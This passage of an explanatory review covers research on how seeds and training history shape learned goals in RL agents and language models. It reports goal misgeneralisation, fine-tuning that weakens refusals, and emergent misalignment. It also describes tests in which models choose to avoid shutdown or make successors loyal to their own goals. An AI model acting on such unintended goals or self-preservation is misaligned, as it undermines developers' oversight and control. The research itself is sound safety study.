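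A single training run can produce more than one stand-in for the intended goal. The CoinRun agents have two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates the reward to come. In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues found that the critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not the coin was there. They then made the wall permeable. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Koch and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour. They don't assume that its network explicitly represents the goal.

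The later version also includes a test of colour against shape. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, and the result was consistent across several seeds. An earlier agent, trained to reach a yellow gem, almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Koch and colleagues attributed such preferences to the network's inductive biases. Shah and colleagues name random effects, such as the initial weights, as another possible influence.

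### A maze small enough to repeat

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to explain the preference for the yellow gem and found two problems with the original test. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In large mazes, this made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so an agent might choose the gem because the line was missing from its picture. The training line and the test gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

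The researchers built a 5 × 5 maze in which both objects were always visible, and redrew the objects in pure colours. The maze had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics chip instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

Each agent played the same 1,000 test levels, none of which it had seen in training. The researchers measured capability by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4 steps, and one that moved at random took 96. The average can mislead if an agent does well on most levels and gets stuck on the rest, but this rarely happened.

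The researchers measured preference as the share of levels in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent can step on one object by accident on its way to the other, so even an agent that pursued only one object would not score 100%. To measure how often this happens, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

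### One hundred agents and a green line

The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds, changing only the seed. When they gave these agents a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but navigated just as well.

The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most kept their navigation skills. Two agents trained the same way could therefore be equally capable but pursue different objects.

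The original result seemed consistent across seeds partly because of the colour of the test line, so the agents' agreement on that one test didn't show that they had learned the same rule.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the split to how the agents receive colour. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either of those grids. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

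| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |
| Blue line | invisible | invisible | visible |
| White line or gem | visible | visible | visible |

An agent that had learned to look for the line only in the red grid wouldn't see a green line, so it would go to the yellow gem. An agent that looked only in the green grid would see both objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think it would prefer the green line, presumably because the line has the familiar shape. The apparent choice between colour and shape would then come from which grid each agent happened to learn to use.

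The textured backgrounds contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which might explain why the red line did not split the agents in the same way. To check this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for the red and green lines were then much more alike. Given a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers of these agents preferred each. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids.

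If the explanation is right, an individual agent that relies on the green grid should prefer a green line to a red one, and a yellow gem to a red line, because it can't see the red line well. Across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second. The link is fairly strong, but weaker than the researchers expected. One exception, which they call Agent-8894 after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. They suggest it may have learned the line's shape as well as its colour.

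Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one grid, so if the explanation is right, the agents should all have learned to look there. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, they again split about evenly between the two. The researchers say that they can't explain this.

### One agent in 512

To look for rarer differences, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, so there are more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 different pairs of objects and measured its preference and capability in each test, producing 22 numbers per agent. To find unusual agents, they sorted the results and used software that detects clusters and outliers.

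Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. An agent that relied mainly on the blue grid would behave this way, since a yellow line is invisible there, but the researchers didn't establish how Agent-439 made its choice. Other agents were odd in different ways:

- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in only one grid, and strongly preferred purple lines.
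- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 had no preference for the original white line over a yellow one, as if they ignored blue.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference at all and navigated well in every test.

Agent-439's preference is real, since with 1,000 levels per test, chance would typically move its score by less than two percentage points. It is much less certain how rare such agents are. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, and that range assumes the researchers had decided beforehand which preference to count. In fact, they searched more than 11,000 numbers for anything unusual, and a search like that will usually find something. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the preferences were so slight that the researchers attributed them to statistical noise.

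### Limits of the maze experiment

The seed determined both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the experiment can't show which led an agent to rely on a particular grid.

The task, a 5 × 5 maze with one object, was also tiny and may have given the agents little reason to learn what a line is. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their agents may not have learned any meaningful general rule. They expect more complex agents that learn from images to have a real preference between colour and shape, although their own agents did not. The colour-grid explanation might therefore not apply to more complex agents.

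They still expect researchers to find goal misgeneralisation in larger models, because underspecification occurs there too. They think a large model could become an outlier because of its seed alone, but say that repeating their experiment on frontier models would be infeasible.

### Training history as a predictor

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training recipe instead of the seed. They trained 298 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in an 8 × 8 maze. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a new goal. In some stages, the maze also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

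The researchers tested each agent in 276 environments, one for each possible pair of 24 objects. Some objects had colours or shapes that never appeared as training goals. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached one object first, the other first, or neither.

An agent could have behaved erratically in these tests, because its training never rewarded it for choosing between two objects. To check for this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. In simplified form, the chance of choosing object A over object B is

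P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If object A scores 2 and object B scores 1, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. The researchers worked out the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly coherent. This figure doesn't measure how well training predicts goals, because the scores came from the same agent's other choices.

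These agents usually relied more on shape than on colour, unlike the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line. The cross had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But while an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned a reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on a red cross.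 Reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### How latent policy gradients work

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young simulate training with a much simpler model than the agent's network. They call the method latent policy gradients. An object's value to the simulated agent is

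v = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list of ten entries that marks the object's colour and shape. The list w contains ten numbers that change during the simulated training. S is a fixed table that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is

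P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The simulation changes w in small steps to increase the objective

J = P + τ · h(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

The first part of J rewards reaching the goal. The second part, h(P), is weighted by τ and is largest when the agent succeeds half the time, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The steps push the goal's value towards 1/τ, which is about 1.43 with the fitted τ of 0.698 and corresponds to reaching the goal about 81% of the time. If the agent has a second stage of training, the simulation continues from the w that the first stage produced.

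A small example shows why the order of training stages can matter. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, every feature's value starts at zero, and the target value is 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. When the goal changes to a red cross, red already contributes 0.5, so red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally. Red ends at 0.75 and cross at 0.25, while diamond stays at 0.5. With the stages reversed, cross ends at 0.5 and diamond at 0.25.

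After the first of these orders, a red diamond is worth 1.25 and a red cross only 1. The simulated agent would choose the red diamond slightly more often, even though it had trained most recently on red crosses. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, the goals would have shared no feature, and blue, diamond, red and cross would each have ended with a value of 0.5 in either order.

In the fitted model, some features are easier to learn than others. According to its table of feature strengths, training on a red cross raises the value of cross about twice as much as it raises the value of red. Training on a red diamond raises the value of red more than that of diamond. This matches what the real agents did.

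Brown and Young chose S, τ and the starting value of w to make the simulated choices match the real ones as closely as possible. These are 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. They compared the method with simpler ones, using a measure of error that is zero for a perfect prediction:

| Method | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
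|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Using only the last stage made the predictions much worse, so an agent's earlier training matters. Ignoring the order made little difference overall. Brown and Young conclude that order effects exist but explain a relatively small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not fully capture these effects. Order can have a strong effect for some pairs of goals and still have a small effect on average.

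In 87.71% of cases, the full method correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. This fell to 79.03% when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures include agents used to fit the model, but the error was almost the same for held-out agents.

### How much is chance?

Brown and Young trained each agent from only one seed, so they couldn't measure how much its preferences would change if they trained it again. Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated a few recipes hundreds of times but did not compare many recipes. Directly estimating how much an agent's preferences depend on the recipe and how much on chance would require many recipes and many runs of each. One could, for example, retrain Brown and Young's 12 one-stage agents from 20 seeds each and compare the variation within each recipe with the variation between recipes.

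The success of Brown and Young's predictions suggests that chance did not dominate. If each agent's preferences were mostly luck, a model given only the agent's training history should have predicted them poorly. Brown and Young also argue that the symmetries among their many recipes partly make up for the missing seeds. For instance, red and blue each occupy one colour grid, so they should be about equally easy to learn, and their fitted strengths were similar, at 4.5 and 4.8.

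But some chance results could look like consistent patterns. The two-stage agents without distractors began as copies of the 12 one-stage agents. If one of those 12 learned an unusual preference by chance, all eight agents copied from it would start with that preference. And if the one-stage agents all began with the same initial weights, a quirk of those weights could make crosses seem easier to learn than they usually are.

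The two studies are compatible. Chance can affect the outcome most when two rules are about equally easy to learn, as with red and green on a black background. When one feature is much easier to learn, most seeds should produce agents that follow it. That would explain why training history predicts so much in Brown and Young's mazes, though only repeated runs could confirm it. Their model may not hold elsewhere, since the original maze agents followed colour and theirs mostly followed shape.

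Neither study shows that chance makes unintended goals more common on average, because neither team compared the same training setup with more and less randomness. If the designer wanted the agents to seek lines, chance moved some agents in the green-line test toward that goal and others away from it. CoinRun is the only one of these games where researchers measured the effect of small changes to the levels. Moving the coin 2% of the time made the intended goal much more common.

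## Refusals and misalignment in language models trained more than once

Researchers can tell which object a maze agent prefers by seeing which one it reaches first. In language models, the behaviour they can count most easily is refusal, when the model declines a harmful request. Developers first pretrain a language model on general text, then post-train it on examples of good answers, including refusals. Both stages involve chance, so researchers can repeat either one and check whether the new model refuses the same requests as the old one.

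### Two pretraining runs on the same data

Chang and colleagues varied the randomness in both pretraining and safety training. They began with 75 published models of about a billion weights each, from 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds per recipe. A data recipe is a collection of text plus the choices about how to filter it, remove duplicates and mix sources. The pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the text. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each model, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models.

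They then sent every model the same 3,212 prompts, each an attempt to get a harmful request past the model's refusals, and collected 20 answers per prompt from each model. Another language model, the judge, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers used these labels to calculate each model's failure rate on every prompt, then correlated the rates between pairs of models. The correlation is 1 if two models' failure rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 if they are unrelated.

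Twenty answers give only a rough failure rate, so even two copies of one model would not correlate at 1. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_A · ρ_B)

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρ_A and ρ_B are the reliabilities of the two models' rates, meaning how well each model's rates would match a second measurement of the same model. If r is 0.78 and both reliabilities are 0.96, the corrected correlation is 0.81. The correction removes the effect of randomness in each model's answers, but not the effect of differences between the models.

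| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run (and therefore data recipe) | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Retraining on the same text therefore changes which prompts succeed almost as much as training on different text.

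Even models with neither in common agree fairly well, because nearly all models refuse certain prompts and fail on certain others. When the researchers removed these broad differences in difficulty from a subset of 1,212 prompts, the gap in agreement between models that share a pretraining run and models from separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

Two runs on the same data still share most of their weaknesses. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked 93.1% as often on a model from another run, compared with 99.4% on another model from the same run. But the rest of the pattern was distinctive enough that the researchers could use failure rates alone to match all 75 models with one post-training seed to their counterparts with the other. With just 50 random prompts, they matched models correctly 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe was much harder, and they succeeded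 for only 24 of 50 models.

### Rerunning from the same seed

To find out whether the seed itself produces the fingerprint, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the 75 models twice more from its original seed, on their own chips. The initial weights matched the original exactly. Models from same-seed runs correlated only slightly more than models from different seeds (0.844 against 0.814), while models that shared a run averaged 0.985 on this recipe. Sharing a seed therefore raised the correlation by less than a fifth as much as sharing a run did.

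Hardware nondeterminism seems a more likely cause of this than the change of hardware, since tiny early differences are enough to make two image networks diverge. The two reruns, which used the same hardware, correlated at 0.851 with each other, while the first rerun correlated at 0.839 with the original, which ran on different hardware. That difference is small enough to be chance.

The researchers also trained two partial reruns. One combined the initial weights of a first run with the data order of a second, and the other did the reverse. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only initial weights, 0.822 between models that shared only data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither, so neither factor had a detectable effect by itself. In the subliminal learning experiments, however, shared initial weights helped traits pass between Pythia models, so two networks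 can apparently have compatible internal structure without failing on the same prompts.

Oddly, sharing the whole seed helps slightly, but sharing either half does not. This may be because same-seed runs take nearly identical steps until rounding errors separate them, whereas runs that share only one half differ from the first step. The experiment doesn't test this, and the small benefit of a shared seed is uncertain because the researchers reran only one seed. The three pairs of original runs with different seeds ranged from 0.793 to 0.833, and the highest was close to the lowest same-seed pair.

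### Which requests get through, and how many

Two models can fail equally often but on different prompts. Suppose model A fails on three prompts 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and model B fails on the same three 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. Both fail half the time overall, but their weaknesses are opposite. A third model with rates of 80%, 40% and 0% has the same pattern of weaknesses as A but fails less often.

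The correlations compare only the patterns of failure. When Chang and colleagues looked at overall failure rates, the data recipe mattered much more. It accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. Better data might therefore reduce how often a model fails, though a model from a new run on that data would still fail on somewhat different prompts.

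Chance in the two training stages accounts for the other half of the variance, so comparing one model per recipe can easily be misleading about which recipe is safer. The percentages are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the data recipe and 16% to 59% for the pretraining run.

The judge also missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which an audit reduced to 27.8%. A judge that repeats its mistakes on similar answers could make related models look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. On their labels, the correlation between models was 0.156 higher for those that shared a pretraining run than for those that didn't. On the judge's labels for the same answers, the difference was 0.203. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the judge, though its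 size is uncertain on the human labels, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294.

All the models come from one family, and the largest has about a billion weights. Replacing the safety data barely changed the gap for the one recipe the researchers checked. With three pretraining runs per recipe, the study is good evidence that outcomes vary, but it can't show how often a recipe produces a rare outlier.

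### Fine-tuning seeds and harmful answers

Many users fine-tune a finished model, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two models, with about one billion and seven billion weights, on two sets of ordinary questions and answers. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and tested the model after each of five passes through the data. The harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

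Fine-tuning made every combination substantially more harmful than the original model, so the average effect did not depend on an unusual seed. The size of the effect did vary between seeds. In the most extreme case, the smaller model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Some of that difference probably comes from the random choice of words in the answers. With 440 requests, this randomness gives each test result a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, so the highest and lowest of five tests on one model would differ by less than 5 points on average. The 9-point gap is probably not all noise, although it is the largest of many comparisons.

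The content of the data mattered more than the seed. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on its own answers, its harmfulness scores were much lower than when they fine-tuned it on people's answers to the same questions.

How much the seed matters can also depend on the training data, as Han (2026) found in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han fine-tuned a model with 27 billion weights to change the style of its Korean answers, and tested it on 8,139 questions about people. The context never contained the answer, so the correct response was always that the answer is unknown. Before fine-tuning, the model chose a definite answer 18.6% of the time. The table shows how this rate changed, in percentage points, after training on four versions of the same 519 examples.

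| Answers in the training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long originals | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Originals, cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 |
| Short, in the new style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 |
| Short, but with doubts and questions kept | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 |

The three seeds gave nearly the same result with the long originals. With the last version, the seed determined whether the model guessed more or less often than before, and the range of results was twenty times as wide. Han could not identify what made this version unstable. Random word choice did not cause the variation, because the model always gave its most probable answer.

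The changes are small, and some could depend on the choice of questions. Only the first of the three seeds trained on the new style differed clearly from the original model when Han accounted for the similar wording of many questions. The evidence for a difference between the long originals and the new style is stronger, because all nine comparisons between their seeds showed a difference in the same direction.

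### The last text before post-training

Two models can also behave alike at one stage of training and then respond differently to the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with about a billion weights. They trained each copy on additional text from a different source, equal to about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. For example, one copy received ordinary web text, and another received harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. They then gave all six copies the same post-training, which they repeated with three seeds.

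After the first stage of post-training, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. The next stage trained them to prefer whichever of two answers another AI model rated higher, and as a side effect they refused less often. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. This 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points across seeds. A different second stage, which rewarded correct arithmetic, also weakened refusals less in the safety-text copy.

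The timing of the safety text mattered. When Lu and colleagues trained one copy on web text and then safety text, it later lost an average of 20.9 points across three tests. A copy trained on the same texts in the opposite order lost 35.9 points. The later text had the lasting influence here, whereas the hypothetical agent learns "run to the right" early and never unlearns it.

The effect also requires enough final text relative to the earlier training text, and the evidence is mixed when that ratio is 0.1%. The advantage was still clear when the researchers trained the same starting model on a tenth as much final text. But when they used the full amount on a model already trained on ten times as much text, the advantage was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, which could easily be chance. At about 0.01%, the effect nearly disappeared in both tests.

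Lu and colleagues varied the content of the text, so their result is about data, not randomness. But it shows that a difference from pretraining can go undetected in ordinary tests and appear only after further training. A chance difference between two pretraining runs might do the same, but testing that would require several runs with the same final text.

The copy trained on safety text was not clearly less harmful either. It also refused more of the harmless requests, and a separate measure of harm in the answers showed at most a weak difference.

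### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a broader fault than weakened refusals. A model fine-tuned on insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Such broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning is called emergent misalignment. If it depended on which low point in the loss a run happened to reach, some runs might learn the narrow task equally well but behave better elsewhere.

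Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a training run that had a lower training loss than another run but also behaved better on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using various schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. Some schedules raised the rate repeatedly, which might move a run from one low point in the loss to another.

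Such runs seemed to exist on a short test of 24 questions about harmful behaviour, where the largest advantage was about 15 points out of 100. On the full set of 320 questions, it was about 2 points. The apparent advantage was mostly noise, as with the lucky image classifiers that did no better on new photos. Behaviour mainly tracked how well a model had learned the bad advice, and models with a lower loss tended to behave worse.

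Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether all the runs reached the same loss minimum or different ones that produce the same misconduct. They used one model and one narrow dataset, and varied the schedule instead of repeating one recipe with many seeds. They also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that training reaches broad misalignment more easily than misconduct confined to the narrow task. Both findings fit the view that the data and inductive bias largely determine the outcome.

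Researchers can also partly predict which questions will draw harmful answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded a model's internal activity on various questions before fine-tuning it on bad examples. The closer the activity on a question was to the activity on the training prompts, the more harmful the model's answer to that question was after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, also changed how much misalignment they caused.

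Much of the variation between questions therefore comes from the data and the original model. This result does not measure the variation between seeds, because two runs could both behave worst on questions close to the training data while one behaves much worse than the other overall.

### Inconsistency within one model

Li and colleagues also found large variation without any retraining. They added one or a few random word fragments to the end of a question, which left its meaning largely unchanged, and averaged the harmfulness of 30 answers to each version. In four fine-tuned models, the average spread between versions of a question ranged from 51 to 74 points out of 100. A model may therefore look safe or dangerous depending on a trivial detail of the test.

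Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency of this general kind. They separate the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The researchers call variance divided by total error the error-incoherence. If the right answer is 10 and a model always says 13, its squared error is 9 and all of it comes from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it says 7 half the time and 13 half the time, its squared error is still 9, but its average answer is 10, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

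Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by retraining a model with different seeds or data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one model fixed and ask it the same question at least 30 times, in some tests also changing the worked examples in the prompt. Their variance therefore describes inconsistency within a model and leaves out differences between training runs. Including both requires a third term:

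error = bias² + variance between runs + average variance within a run

Here the bias is a property of the recipe, averaged over all its runs. The table shows three recipes that have the same total error when the right answer is 10.

| What the recipe produces | Bias² | Variance between runs | Variance within a run | Incoherence of a single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model always says 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
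| Half the models always say 7, half always say 13 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Every model says 7 half the time and 13 half the time | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

A test of one model can't distinguish the first recipe from the second. If chance gave some runs a consistent unintended goal, Hägele and colleagues' method would count the resulting errors as bias, even though training with another seed might have avoided them.

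The researchers tested models that were current in mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were more incoherent than its shorter ones and about equally accurate.

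Hägele and colleagues argue from this that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI system that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still expect problems when developers train for badly chosen goals.

However, incoherence is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 2, total error falls from 12 to 3 but incoherence rises from 25% to 67%. The method also needs a clearly defined right answer, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. Their results are much stronger evidence about how these models usually fail than about whether a few training runs produce a model with a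 consistent wrong goal.

### From conduct to goals

When Koch and colleagues studied game agents, they required that a goal help predict behaviour. By that standard, the refusal studies show how models behave but are not evidence of goals. Chang and colleagues found that two runs fail on different prompts, but those failures don't suggest that either model is pursuing a particular outcome. The same is true of the harmfulness scores after fine-tuning, the guesses about people in Han's test and the refusals Lu and colleagues measured.

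Emergent misalignment looks more like a goal because the misconduct spreads to unrelated questions. Li and colleagues tested one version of this idea, that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona, by comparing fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. Misconduct consistently faded in the fine-tuned models as questions moved further from the training data, but did not consistently do so in the instructed models. This is evidence against such a persona, though answers to single questions can't show what either kind of model would do in a long task.

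Of the language model results, those in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) come closest to measuring goals. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and had them choose between an aligned action and one that would serve many possible goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one example, the model chooses whether its successor will be loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

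A model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding text about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the training data, reduced this to 9%, while adding text about misbehaving ones raised it to 51%. After the same post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

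Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training with several seeds. The 36-point drop is much larger than the seed effects in the fine-tuning studies, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point rise is less certain, particularly since it did not appear on a second set of questions. Both results come from multiple-choice answers, which measure a tendency and not whether a model would carry out a plan.

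Repeating the experiment would show whether models from different seeds also make different choices about shutdown or successors. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an NVIDIA H100 chip, so training the four main versions from five seeds each would take about 400,000 hours.

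## Whether variation between runs shrinks as models grow

Repeating a large pretraining run is so expensive that researchers mostly study randomness in small models. How well their results apply to large models depends on how variation between runs changes with size. If it shrinks, results from small models overstate the effect of the seed in large ones, and a developer who trains one large model gets a fairly typical one. If it stays the same or grows, the developer's next run could produce a model that behaves quite differently from the one they tested.

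Variation can also shrink on one measure while growing on another. Even in small models, the loss on ordinary text barely depends on the seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only about 0.008 in final loss across five runs of a model with 300 million weights. Averaging the predictions of such models still improved the loss, so they had not all learned to make the same predictions.

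### Fifty small language models

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The Pythia family already included one run per size, and they added nine more at each. All 50 runs used the same text and settings, but each had its own initial weights and batches.

Runs of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and their training followed a similar course. Their individual answers matched less well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

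κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If two models would match on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they match on 62.5%.

Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and they were the only runs whose loss spiked during training. The researchers also used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. The normal runs passed through the states in order, while the outliers skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one.

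The outliers diverged from the usual course of training long before their test scores fell. This would not have helped a developer much, because the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

If two outliers fell at random among the 50 runs, both would be at the largest size about 4% of the time. That is some evidence against the idea that variation simply shrinks with size, but two cases are too few to establish a trend. Both outliers are also failures of capability, which ordinary tests reveal.

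Some mistakes appear whatever the seed. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They tested nine more runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The runs differed in seed, data order or initial weights, but early in training every run went through a period of preferring the repeated name, "John". At their low points, the models chose the correct name only 27.7% of the time on average.

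### Four phases of agreement

Two models can choose the same next word but differ in how confident they are. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared the full list of probabilities that each model gives to possible next words. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

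Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to the word s, and the sum covers every possible next word. The divergence is zero if the two models give every word the same probability. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%. Its divergence from a model that gives them 80% and 20% is about 0.04, and from one that gives them 60% and 40% it is about 0.23, although all three models prefer "yes".

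Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of runs and over 4,662 positions in ordinary text. They define convergence as the negative of this average, so it rises as the models become more alike. Using five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size, they found four phases:

- Until about step 16, every model gives all words nearly equal probability, and agreement hardly changes.
- From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each word is, and agreement rises sharply.
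- From step 256 to 2,000, they begin to use the preceding words, each in its own way. Agreement falls sharply, even though every model is getting better at prediction.
- After step 2,000, agreement slowly recovers.

In the last phase of training, runs of larger models regained agreement faster. Runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. This is the most direct evidence that variation shrinks with size, even though the 410-million-weight group included one of the two outliers.

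However, the runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended training further apart than they had begun. Common words make up most of ordinary text, so average agreement could improve while the runs still disagreed in unusual situations.

### Repeated runs at one to three billion weights

In models with 1.3 billion weights, the amount of variation depends on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes such models trained from eight seeds on 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Their benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when every run used the same data order, but perplexity, a measure based on the loss, was relatively stable. So was accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

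A check at 3 billion weights found much less variation. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a short warm-up on artificial symbols helps a model learn language. They pretrained their comparison model, which had no warm-up, from three seeds on 21 billion tokens. Its average scores on ten tests were 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. The benefit of the warm-up also varied little, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

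Scores varied more on narrower tests. Three models trained with different seeds had overall accuracies between 79.7% and 81.3% on a grammar benchmark. On the part that tests words such as "ever", which fit only in certain contexts, they scored 58.5%, 66.1% and 66.5%. Scores on this part also changed a lot during a single run, so the 8-point gap may not be a lasting difference between the models.

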